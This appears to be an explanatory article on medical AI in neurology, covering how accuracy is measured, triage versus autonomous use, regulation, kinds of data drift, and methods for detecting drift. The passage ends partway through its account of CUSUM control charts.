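# Data drift, error types and safe handover to clinicians in medical AI, with examples from neurology

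## What clinical decision support does and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician make decisions about a particular patient by providing information such as a flag on a scan, a risk score or written advice. Some of it follows rules that people wrote, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Much of the newer software uses machine learning. Developers give a model thousands of past cases with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs match those answers well enough to try it on new patients.

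Acute neurology adopted such tools early. Brain tissue dies by the minute during a stroke, and the specialists who read brain scans best are not always on duty. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (Dorochowicz, Kacała and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 studies of four commercial products, lists that shortage among the reasons the software spread rapidly in stroke care. But the software makes mistakes, its error rate can change after installation, and its output helps a patient only when someone acts on it.

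### From scan to treatment

When a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall, confused and with a headache, doctors worry about intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding inside the skull. The usual test is a CT scan without contrast dye. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (Roshan, Al-Shaikhli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hospital uses Viz.ai ICH, a commercial program that finds such bleeds on scans. If the program detects a bleed, it sends an alert to the radiologist's phone or web application within two minutes of the end of the scan. If the hospital has connected it to the radiologists' image archive, the program is also meant to move the scan to the top of their reading list. A neuroradiologist, a specialist in images of the brain, then reads the scan and decides whether there is a bleed. The treating team chooses between medical treatment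 and surgery.

The program can change how soon those last steps begin but takes no part in them. Software that moves suspicious examinations up the queue or sends an alert, without giving a diagnosis, is called triage software. If it raises no alert, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it.

A missed bleed delays the patient's care, and the bleeding may grow in the meantime. Roshan and colleagues report that over 75% of ICH patients die or suffer severe disability. A false alarm takes the radiologist away from another patient's scan. Some false alarms do little harm because the program reacted to a large tumour or a clotted aneurysm that warranted an early look anyway.

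Large vessel occlusion (LVO) is an emergency in which one of the brain's main arteries is blocked. Radiologists look for it on CT angiography, a scan that uses injected contrast dye to make the arteries visible. Specialists can often remove the clot through a catheter. If the software misses the blockage and nobody else notices it quickly, the patient loses brain tissue that the procedure could have saved. After a false alarm, staff may call in the catheter team or start an ambulance transfer to a larger hospital for a patient who has no clot to remove.

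Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Patients in intensive care can have seizures without visible jerking, which only EEG reveals. Software can search many hours of recordings for stretches that look like a seizure. If the software misses a seizure, the seizure continues untreated and may injure the brain. If it raises a false alarm, clinicians may give the patient sedating drugs that have no benefit.

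Written advice is the newest of these tasks. A clinician might ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce prose, whether a stroke patient who takes a blood thinner can safely receive a clot-dissolving drug. The patient may bleed if the answer omits a contraindication, or may go without a treatment that would have helped if the answer includes a false one. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these tools differ from image software because they accept open-ended questions, can answer similar questions differently, and can produce false statements that look entirely credible.

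### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 scans

The standard measures of accuracy come from sorting cases into four groups. In an invented example, a hospital runs bleed-detection software on 1,000 head scans, of which 100 show a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 85 | 18 | 103 |
| No alert | 15 | 882 | 897 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. If it flags 85 of 100 such patients, its sensitivity is 85%, and the other 15 are misses. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software does not flag. If it does not flag 882 of 900 such patients, its specificity is 98%, and the other 18 are false alarms.

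A radiologist who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which neither figure measures. This probability is calculated along the rows of the table. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 85 of 103, or 82.5%. The negative predictive value is the share of results without an alert that are correct, 882 of 897, or 98.3%. Both depend on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned, so one hospital's values cannot be applied to another without adjustment.

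A negative predictive value of 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never raised an alert would reach 90% on these scans, where 900 of the 1,000 patients have no bleed. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead for the same reason. It is 96.7% here, but would still be 90% for a program that never raised an alert. When a disease is uncommon, the number of misses is more informative than either percentage.

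The figures in the invented table are close to those from a real study. Roshan and colleagues tested the software Viz.ai ICH on 4,203 consecutive head scans from five months at one hospital in Florida. Nearly 390 of the scans (9.2%) showed a bleed, and the software missed fewer than 60 of these. Sensitivity was 85.3%, specificity 98.3%, positive predictive value 81.3% and negative predictive value 98.7%. The sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases. For bleeds within the brain tissue, it was 99% for volumes above 5 cubic centimetres and 84% for volumes of 5 cubic centimetres or less.

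Published accuracy figures vary much more for LVO. Dorochowicz and colleagues found sensitivities mostly between 78% and 97% and specificities between 74% and 97%. If 100 of 1,000 angiograms showed a blockage, a specificity of 97% would mean 27 false alarms and one of 74% would mean 234, enough for staff to learn to ignore the alerts. The studies differ in their patients, software versions and the arteries they counted, so the figures cannot be used to rank the products. In the one direct comparison the review describes, which included only 50 patients, two products found 78% and 74% of the blockages, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

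To produce a yes-or-no alert, the software usually gives each scan a score and alerts when the score is above a cut-off, called the **threshold**. Lowering the threshold finds more bleeds but raises more false alarms. In the invented hospital, a lower threshold might give a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 94%. There would then be 8 misses instead of 15, but 54 false alarms instead of 18, and the positive predictive value would be 63%. The better setting can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. That differs between a queue in which a radiologist reads every scan by evening and a night shift on which an alert wakes a surgeon.

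Some software shows the clinician a probability of disease. **Calibration** is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases given 20%, about 20% should have the disease. Calibration is separate from sensitivity and specificity. If a model's probabilities were half the true values for every patient, it would still rank patients correctly by risk, and with a lower threshold it would detect the same bleeds. But a clinician who sent a patient home after reading "20%" would be accepting a 40% risk.

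All these measures depend on a **reference standard**, the judgment or test result that a study takes as the truth. Roshan and colleagues used the neuroradiologists' reports, and a neuroradiologist with ten years' experience rechecked the software's false positives. Any bleed that both the report and the software missed would therefore count as a correct negative, so the true sensitivity may be slightly lower than 85.3%. Studies of LVO software can use a firmer standard when patients go on to have a catheter angiogram, which shows the artery directly. Other studies rely on expert consensus. Experts often disagree about whether an EEG pattern is a seizure. Written advice may have several acceptable answers, so researchers must first decide what counts as an error.

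### Triage, diagnostic aid and autonomous use

The consequences of the 15 misses depend on who looks at the scans after the software does. With triage software, a radiologist still reads all 1,000 scans, and the 15 patients wait longer than they should.

A diagnostic aid goes further and offers a finding or measurement for the clinician to use in reading the scan. One example for stroke is CINA-ASPECTS (American College of Radiology, 2024), which divides the brain on a CT scan into set regions, assesses each for damage and combines the results into a single score for the extent of the stroke. It is authorised for patients already known to have a blocked artery. An error in the score can enter the diagnosis directly unless the clinician checks the regions and disagrees. The boundary between triage and diagnosis is easy to cross in practice, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote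 to health care providers about this problem with stroke software.

With autonomous software, care proceeds on the software's result without a clinician reading the same data. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, identifies LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, as the first autonomous diagnostic system. If bleed-detection software worked this way, nobody would look at the 897 scans it did not flag, and the 15 patients whose bleeds it missed would go home.

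In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper for comment, which proposes a scale of autonomy for medical software built on generative AI (AI that produces text or images). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the scale as running from purely informational outputs, such as a risk score, to actions such as prescribing a drug. The FDA would consider both where the software falls on this scale and how much harm a wrong output could do.

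### How many such tools there are, and how much hospitals use them

The best public count of medical devices that use AI is the FDA's list of those it has authorised. Radiology held about 76% of the list in December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 devices, with 1,230 under radiology (again 76%) and 76 under neurology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The neurology figure understates the number of devices relevant to the field. The labels follow the FDA's committees, so a triage tool for scans can be listed under radiology even though neurologists or emergency physicians act on its alerts, as Lee and Youn note in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

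The total can also include the same product more than once, because Lee and Youn followed the list in counting a new version with its own authorisation as a separate entry. The FDA says the list is incomplete, as MedTech Dive notes in its tracker of these devices.

A large group of decision support tools may never appear on the FDA's list of authorised devices, because in 2016 the US Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. One is that it must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a recording device, which keeps software for CT, angiography and EEG under the FDA, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley. Another is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that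 they need not rely primarily on the software, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that answers clinicians' written questions could meet all four criteria. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI as of September 2026, but this does not show how many clinicians consult language models.

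Lee and Youn write that authorisation "is not adoption". Stanford HAI says that clinics have been slow to take up radiology software and that most systems in use lack robust performance monitoring. Hospitals told ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, that they have no consistent way to know whether their AI tools perform as intended.

Evidence of benefit to patients is even scarcer. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and the literature for every device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. He could link 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and 3 to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. There is some evidence that stroke software speeds up treatment. In the studies that Dorochowicz and colleagues reviewed, hospitals with Viz.ai began clot removal 11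 to 25 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival. However, several studies in this field compare a hospital's results with its own earlier ones, so other improvements over the same period could account for part of any gain they find.

### Locked and updated models

A locked model keeps the same internal settings until the manufacturer releases a new version. A locked image model therefore gives the same output for the same scan. Other models change during use, either because the manufacturer retrains them at intervals or, in principle, because they learn from each new case.

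American regulation developed around products that do not change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission when the manufacturer wants to change it. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers avoid some of these submissions by using a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in its original application the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (about 10%) had such a plan.

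Software updates make accuracy figures harder to interpret. Viz.ai ICH was updated several times after the Florida study, gaining, among other things, a measurement of how far a bleed has pushed the brain to one side. The 85.3% figure applies to the version that Roshan and colleagues tested. With language models, the version can be hard to identify because many tools run on another company's model, and a change to that model or to the instructions it is given can alter the answers.

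A locked model always responds to a given scan in the same way, but the scans it receives can change. The Florida hospital used scanners from a single manufacturer and images in slices 2.5 millimetres thick. If a hospital buys a different scanner or begins to scan patients with milder injuries, the model receives images unlike those used to measure its sensitivity.

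## Kinds of distribution shift and which of them do harm

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. It can exist from the first day if a hospital's patients differ from those in the developers' data. Shift that develops after installation is called data drift. Some shifts leave a tool as accurate as before while others triple its false alarms, and the size of the change in the data is a poor guide to which will happen.

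### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for everything the software receives about a patient, such as the image data of a head scan, and Y for the correct answer, such as "bleed" or "no bleed". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In the first version, P(X) describes which scans arrive, and P(Y|X) is the probability of a bleed given a particular scan. In the second, P(Y) is the prevalence of bleeds, and P(X|Y) describes what scans look like in patients who have a bleed and in patients who don't. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, define each kind of shift by the factor that changes and the factor that stays fixed:

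- **Covariate shift**: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital starts to scan more people over 80, so more of its scans show shrunken brains, but any particular image is as likely to show a bleed as before.
- **Prevalence shift**: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. More patients with bleeds arrive, but the bleeds look as they always did, and so do the scans without one. Other names for this are prior shift, label shift and target drift.
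- **Concept shift**: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The same scans arrive, but the correct answer for some of them is now different, for example because doctors have redefined the disease.

Real changes often mix these kinds of shift. Even on its own, prevalence shift changes P(Y|X) as a mathematical consequence, because the same faint bright patch is more likely to be blood in a hospital where bleeds are common. It differs from concept shift in that P(X|Y) stays fixed, so its effect on the software is predictable.

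*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The group defines the kinds of shift more loosely, naming only the factor that changes, so one event can belong to several kinds. It also counts a changed alert threshold as concept drift. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a new threshold changes the software's answers but not the scans or the truth. More usefully, the group warns that a fall in accuracy does not show which kind of shift caused it, because all three can produce the same fall.

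Data drift also differs from performance drift, which is a change over time in how often, or in which cases, the software is wrong. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) shows how easily the two are confused. It compared heart rates in a large set of intensive-care records and found averages of 84.9 beats per minute in 2008–2010 and 83.9 in 2020–2022. With more than 40,000 stays, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to change anyone's treatment. The paper presents it as evidence of concept drift, although comparing inputs does not show whether P(Y|X) or any model's errors changed.

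A model's predicted risks can become miscalibrated over time even while it still ranks patients correctly. If the model is locked, a lasting change in accuracy or calibration requires some change in P(X,Y), but a manufacturer's update can make a model worse even when that distribution stays the same.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

The invented hospital in the previous section had bleeds on 10% of its scans, and its software had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. Suppose the same software also runs in a trauma centre where 30% of scans show a bleed, an emergency department where 15% do, and a clinic where 5% do. The table gives the results for 2,000 scans at each.

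| Prevalence | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 510 | 90 | 28 | 95% | 94% |
| 15% | 255 | 45 | 34 | 88% | 97% |
| 10% | 170 | 30 | 36 | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 85 | 15 | 38 | 69% | 99% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row. The fifth column is easiest to calculate using odds. An alert multiplies the odds of a bleed by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.85/0.02, or 42.5. At 5% prevalence, an alert raises the odds from 1:19 to 42.5:19, a probability of 69%. At 30% prevalence, it raises them from 3:7 to 127.5:7, a probability of 95%.

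A radiologist who moves from the trauma centre to the clinic will find that nearly one alert in three is false, compared with one in twenty before. The software responds to scans with and without a bleed exactly as it did at the trauma centre, although it would seem to have got worse. The negative predictive value rises only because fewer patients at the clinic have bleeds.

Stated probabilities need more care. Suppose developers calibrated a model in the trauma centre, and the clinic installs it unchanged. The model gives one scan a 20% risk, which is odds of 1 to 4. The odds of a bleed before any scan are about eight times lower in the clinic, so the correct odds for this scan are about 1 to 33, a risk of 3%. A clinician who took the 20% literally would greatly overestimate the danger.

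Developers often test software on collections with extra cases of disease to measure sensitivity precisely. If half the scans showed a bleed, the positive predictive value in this example would be 98%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from such enriched collections may not apply in routine practice.

Sensitivity and specificity do change when the mix of cases changes within the diseased or the healthy group, because P(X|Y) is then no longer fixed. In the Florida study, sensitivity was 99% for large bleeds in the brain tissue and 84% for small ones. If half of a hospital's bleeds in the brain tissue were large, the average sensitivity would be about 92%. If only a tenth were large, it would be about 86%, even though the software's sensitivity for each size of bleed was unchanged.

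Specificity likewise depends on the patients who have no bleed. Tumours caused some of the false alarms in Florida, so a cancer centre could expect more false alarms. Yousef and colleagues use the term spectrum bias for the distortion caused by a test collection with too few subtle or rare cases.

Prevalence and case mix usually change together. A hospital that begins to scan people after minor falls will find bleeds on a smaller share of scans, and those bleeds will tend to be smaller. The model's positive predictive value will fall because bleeds are rarer, which is harmless, as the table shows. But its sensitivity may also fall because smaller bleeds are easier to miss, which is harmful. Counting false alarms won't reveal a fall in sensitivity, so the hospital has to check scans without an alert for missed bleeds.

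### When the measurement changes

When laboratories and radiology departments replace equipment, the numbers or images that reach the software can change even though the patients are the same. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital admission within a year, so that nurses can follow them up first. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring system flagged the change in mid-2023, and that the recorded values moved further from those in the training data over 18 months.

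Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Since the risk barely changed for most patients, these figures fit better with a conspicuous shift that did almost no harm than with Noori and colleagues' interpretation, that small drifts could grow into clinically meaningful errors. LDH was one of 48 inputs, and Noori and colleagues acknowledge that a change in a more important one could have mattered more.

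A much less noticeable change did far more damage in breast screening. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system that reads mammograms. After a minor software update to the X-ray equipment, the system recommended recalling women for more tests three times as often, although the AI model itself had not changed.

This can happen because of the threshold. Most scans are normal, and many of them may score just below it, so an update that raises every score slightly can push a large number over. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which tripled the false alarms in the invented hospital. The harm from a shift therefore depends on how heavily the model relies on the changed input and how many patients score near the threshold, neither of which can be measured by comparing old and new inputs.

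Rotalinti and colleagues classify new kits and scanner updates as covariate shift. This fits the strict definition only if X means the patient's true enzyme level or anatomy. The software receives a number or an image, and after the switch the same number can correspond to a different state of health, so P(Y|X) changes too. A model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly would need no repair under pure covariate shift, but after a change of test kit it would need its inputs converted or its settings adjusted.

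Brain MRI provides an example from neurology. Patients with multiple sclerosis lose brain tissue faster than healthy people, at about 0.5% to 1.35% a year according to *Reliability of brain atrophy measurements in multiple sclerosis using MRI*. Neurologists can estimate this loss with software that compares scans from different years. In 2016 the University Hospital Basel replaced a 1.5-tesla scanner with a 3-tesla model from the same manufacturer, doubling the magnetic field strength. For *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis*, Sinnecker, Schädelin and colleagues (2022) scanned 20 patients and 26 healthy volunteers on both machines, typically three and a half months apart.

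The patients' brains appeared to have shrunk by 4.1%, and the healthy volunteers' brains by 3.4%. At the usual rates, a patient with multiple sclerosis would take two and a half to seven years to lose 3.4%. A neurologist who trusted the software's result could conclude that a treatment was failing.

Sinnecker and colleagues corrected the patients' results by adding back the 3.4% they had measured in the volunteers, which left an average loss of 0.7%. The correction works for groups, but the corrected values for individuals still had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, as large as a year's true loss. It also assumes that the volunteers' brains did not change between the scans, and it applies only to this pair of scanners. Adjusting the brightness of the images with standard methods did not help.

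Upgrading an MRI system is a smaller change than switching field strength, but it can also disturb the measurements. *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade* compares scans of healthy volunteers under 50 taken before and after an upgrade, three to five months apart. After the upgrade, some structures deep in the brain measured up to 8.5% larger. The measured volume of white-matter lesions, a marker of disease in the small blood vessels that doctors also consider in dementia, was 68% smaller. Healthy people of this age usually have few such lesions, so the absolute difference may have been small. Repeat measurements on either system alone agreed well for nearly all brain regions, so a hospital that tested only the new system's consistency would have missed the change.

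### When the correct answer changes

In stroke treatment, the correct response to a scan can change even when the scans stay the same. Blockages in the medium-sized branches beyond the brain's main arteries cause 25% to 40% of strokes due to a blocked artery, according to *MeVO*, a review of the treatment evidence by Mansour, Ossama and colleagues (2026). Before 2025, there were no randomised trials to support removing clots from these branches. *Influence of recent randomized MeVO trials on current practice patterns* describes how specialists decided case by case, often relying on their own experience and skill.

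Three trials then found no benefit. In ESCAPE-MeVO, with 530 patients, 41.6% of those who had the procedure recovered with little or no disability, compared with 43.1% of those who had usual care alone, and the procedure led to more bleeding and deaths. DISTAL, with 543 patients, found no difference in disability. Investigators stopped DISCOUNT after 163 patients, when 60% of the treated group and 77% of the comparison group were living independently. *Advances in Reperfusion Therapy and Cytoprotection for Acute Ischemic Stroke* summarises a 2026 guideline on acute stroke that advises against the procedure for most of these arteries.

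Another trial, ORIENTAL-MeVO, had a different result in 2026. It enrolled 563 patients in China, all with at least 6 points on the NIHSS, a bedside scale of stroke severity that runs from 0 to 42. Of the patients treated with thrombectomy, 58.6% became independent, against 46.6% of the others. Mansour and colleagues attribute the different result mainly to severity, since the median score was 10 in this trial and 6 in DISTAL. Severity may not be the whole explanation, because *Evidence, strategies, and pathways for thrombectomy in medium vessel occlusion stroke* lists a score above 5, or a lower score with a disabling deficit, among the entry criteria of ESCAPE-MeVO as well.

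Whether this counts as concept shift for a software product depends on what its alert means. The trials changed nothing if Y is "an artery is blocked", but if Y is "this patient needs the catheter team", the correct answer for many angiograms changed in 2025 and may have changed again for some in 2026. That answer now also depends on the severity score, which is not in the image, so a model retrained on angiograms alone could not determine it. Monitoring the inputs would show no change. The trials tested a treatment, not software, so they don't show how many alerts from existing products have become unhelpful.

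### When the tool changes the data

Clinicians act on a tool's output, and their actions can change the data the tool receives next. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern uses a model called BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori and colleagues analysed records of its use in 212 patients. Within four hours of a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a blood test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, compared with 60% in control periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but staff may also have noticed the same deterioration themselves, and the data can't separate these explanations.

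If alarms do prompt tests, they also affect later predictions, because BEACON's risk score depended on how recent the last lactate result was. Among patients who went on to have circulatory failure within eight hours, Noori and colleagues found an average predicted risk of 0.18 when the last result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A patient could therefore get a low score just because nobody had tested their lactate recently.

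Successful treatment creates a further problem because it changes P(Y|X), preventing the outcome that would have confirmed the prediction. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and early treatment prevents this in 30 of the 60. The records then show only 30 correct warnings, although 60 were justified, so better responses by staff make the model appear less accurate. If the manufacturer retrains the model on these records, the new version learns that such patients are at low risk and may stop warning about them.

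Software that detects something already present is less affected by how doctors respond to it than software that makes forecasts. A bleed is on the scan whether or not anyone responds to the alert, but a forecast that a small bleed will grow may turn out wrong because doctors prevented the growth. Detection software can still influence which patients get a confirmatory test, such as a catheter angiogram, and therefore which of its errors are found.

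### Do clinical models inevitably get worse?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. The models predicted the weather in Basel, flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 stocks, and delays to patients' examinations at four outpatient facilities. Only four of the datasets came from health care and none involved a diagnosis, so the 91% is not a failure rate for medical AI.

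For each combination, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained the model on one year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and divided its mean squared error by the error at the time of training. This ratio measures relative change, not harm. If a model explains 90% of the variation in an outcome and its squared error doubles, it still explains about 80%, provided the outcome varies as much as before. Vela and colleagues also chose datasets without abrupt changes, so the experiment doesn't represent cases such as a hospital replacing its scanner.

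Their results also show that models don't always degrade over time. One model's error on the patient data hardly changed for several years, although the data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers. On one set of weather data, a linear regression model stayed accurate throughout, while a neural network began to degrade after a year. Vela and colleagues concluded that data drift alone can't explain why a model fails or show when it needs retraining.

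*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides more direct evidence from medicine. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. He used the AUROC to measure how well each system ranked patients. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. He measured calibration partly by the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the model's high risk estimates tend to be too high and its low ones too low.

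| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from CT and MRI | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

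All four systems got worse on both measures. In systems A and B, calibration slipped within months while the ranking was almost intact, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration generally fails first, but system D, the only one that used images, fits this pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

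Changes in the patient population explained little of the loss of calibration. The loss was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available. In systems A and B, the inputs that went missing most were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed. These associations don't prove a cause, and four anonymised systems at one organisation can't show how common such decline is elsewhere. Part of the initial drop may reflect differences between the validation data and live data that existed from the first day.

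Some shifts reverse. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that patients' blood lactate and albumin differed from the training data in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but no longer differed significantly in 2023. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues studied an administrative model that predicts missed appointments. Its AUROC averaged 0.646 on ordinary days and fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. A model retrained on data from a temporary shift could perform worse once conditions returned to normal. In San Diego, a language model that extracted information for sepsis reports showed no sign of data shift, although it was followed for only 89 days.

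The evidence therefore supports regular checks but not a standard rate of decay or a fixed lifetime for clinical models. An average over all patients can also hide serious errors. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) compared up-to-date models with versions from the year before and found that using the older version reduced performance much more in certain groups of patients than in the whole population. At Mount Sinai, the missed-appointments model predicted an average risk of 31.7% for evening visits, but patients missed 58.5% of them. These visits made up 0.07% of all predictions, too few to visibly affect the model's overall accuracy.

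## How drift is detected and corrected

A hospital can check whether its bleed-detection software still works by monitoring the scans that go in, monitoring the software's outputs, comparing those outputs with radiologists' reports, or confirming what each patient really had. Monitoring the scans takes the least effort because the hospital already has them, and monitoring the outputs takes little more. Comparing outputs with reports takes labour or further software, and confirming diagnoses takes experts' time and sometimes months of follow-up. Only the last two checks reveal errors directly, so the first two mainly help staff decide when the others are worth doing.

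### Comparing old and new scans

A test for input drift compares recent scans with a reference set from a period when the software performed acceptably. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the general rule that monitoring software measures how much the two distributions differ and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a chosen limit. The comparison is simple for a single quantity, such as patients' age. A scan has far too many pixels to compare one by one, so a neural network first condenses each image into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. Similar images have similar embeddings.

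One common measure of the difference between two sets of embeddings is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that equals 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A usual choice is k(x,y) = exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance.
2. Find the average similarity between pairs of old scans, between pairs of new scans, and between mixed pairs with one old and one new scan.
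3. Calculate MMD² = (old pairs) + (new pairs) − 2 × (mixed pairs).
4. Shuffle all the scans into two random groups and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 for old pairs and 0.60 for new pairs. If nothing has changed, mixed pairs will also average about 0.60, and MMD² will be close to 0. If a new scanner makes recent images look different, mixed pairs might average only 0.45, and MMD² would be 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

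The classifier two-sample test also detects drift, by training a second model to tell old scans from new ones. If the model's AUROC is near 0.5 on examples it wasn't trained on, it can't distinguish the two sets. An AUROC near 1 means they differ clearly.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, examined whether such tests predict a loss of accuracy. They used a model with fixed settings that judges whether a small patch of a microscope slide contains tumour. The slides came from five hospitals. Three used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different one. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of these two hospitals and compared the batches' distance from the reference with the ordinary variation within it.

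| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, as a multiple of ordinary variation | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of ordinary variation | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUROC for finding tumour | about −0.25 | slight rise |

Every test detected the shift at both hospitals, and the classifier easily separated old patches from new ones, but the model lost accuracy at only one hospital. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new data lie from the centre of the old data relative to the old data's spread, was twice as large at the hospital where the model did well, so an administrator who used it to decide where to switch the model off would have chosen the wrong hospital.

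The two hospitals show that a large shift can be harmless, but two are too few to estimate how often this happens. The 20 batches add little evidence because they must overlap heavily, with 5,000 patches each drawn from a hospital that has only 34,904.

Input checks can still find problems worth fixing. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. At one trust, it marked 78 of 898 images as unusual. That count means little, because the method set its threshold just above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores and so was bound to mark nearly a tenth of them. But most of the marked images had a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient, an implant or an artefact, and staff can correct some of these by repeating the X-ray.

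### Charting the software's outputs

The simplest output to monitor is the share of scans that trigger an alert. Anyone tracking it would have noticed, probably within days, that the mammography system's recall recommendations had tripled after an X-ray update. A missed bleed, however, lowers the alert rate only slightly.

The invented hospital from the first section gets 103 alerts per 1,000 scans. That number would fall to 93 if sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, but also if the software worked as before and the share of patients with bleeds fell from 10% to 8.8%. If the software missed ten more bleeds and raised ten more false alarms, the count would stay at 103, and nobody monitoring only the count would notice the change.

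An alert rate also varies by chance from week to week. Hospitals have long used **control charts** to separate chance variation from real change in measures such as infection rates. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes how to apply these charts to AI. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, is good for detecting small, persistent changes because it adds up evidence that would be too weak on any single day.

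Luis and colleagues used a version that allows for differences between patients. For each type of finding, they first estimated from a baseline period how likely the software was to report it, given the patient's age and sex. The chart then tests whether the odds of a positive output have doubled. If an alert was expected with probability *p*, doubled odds would make the probability 2*p*/(1+*p*). Each new scan changes a running score as follows:

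- After an alert, add ln(2/(1+*p*)).
- After no alert, subtract ln(1+*p*).
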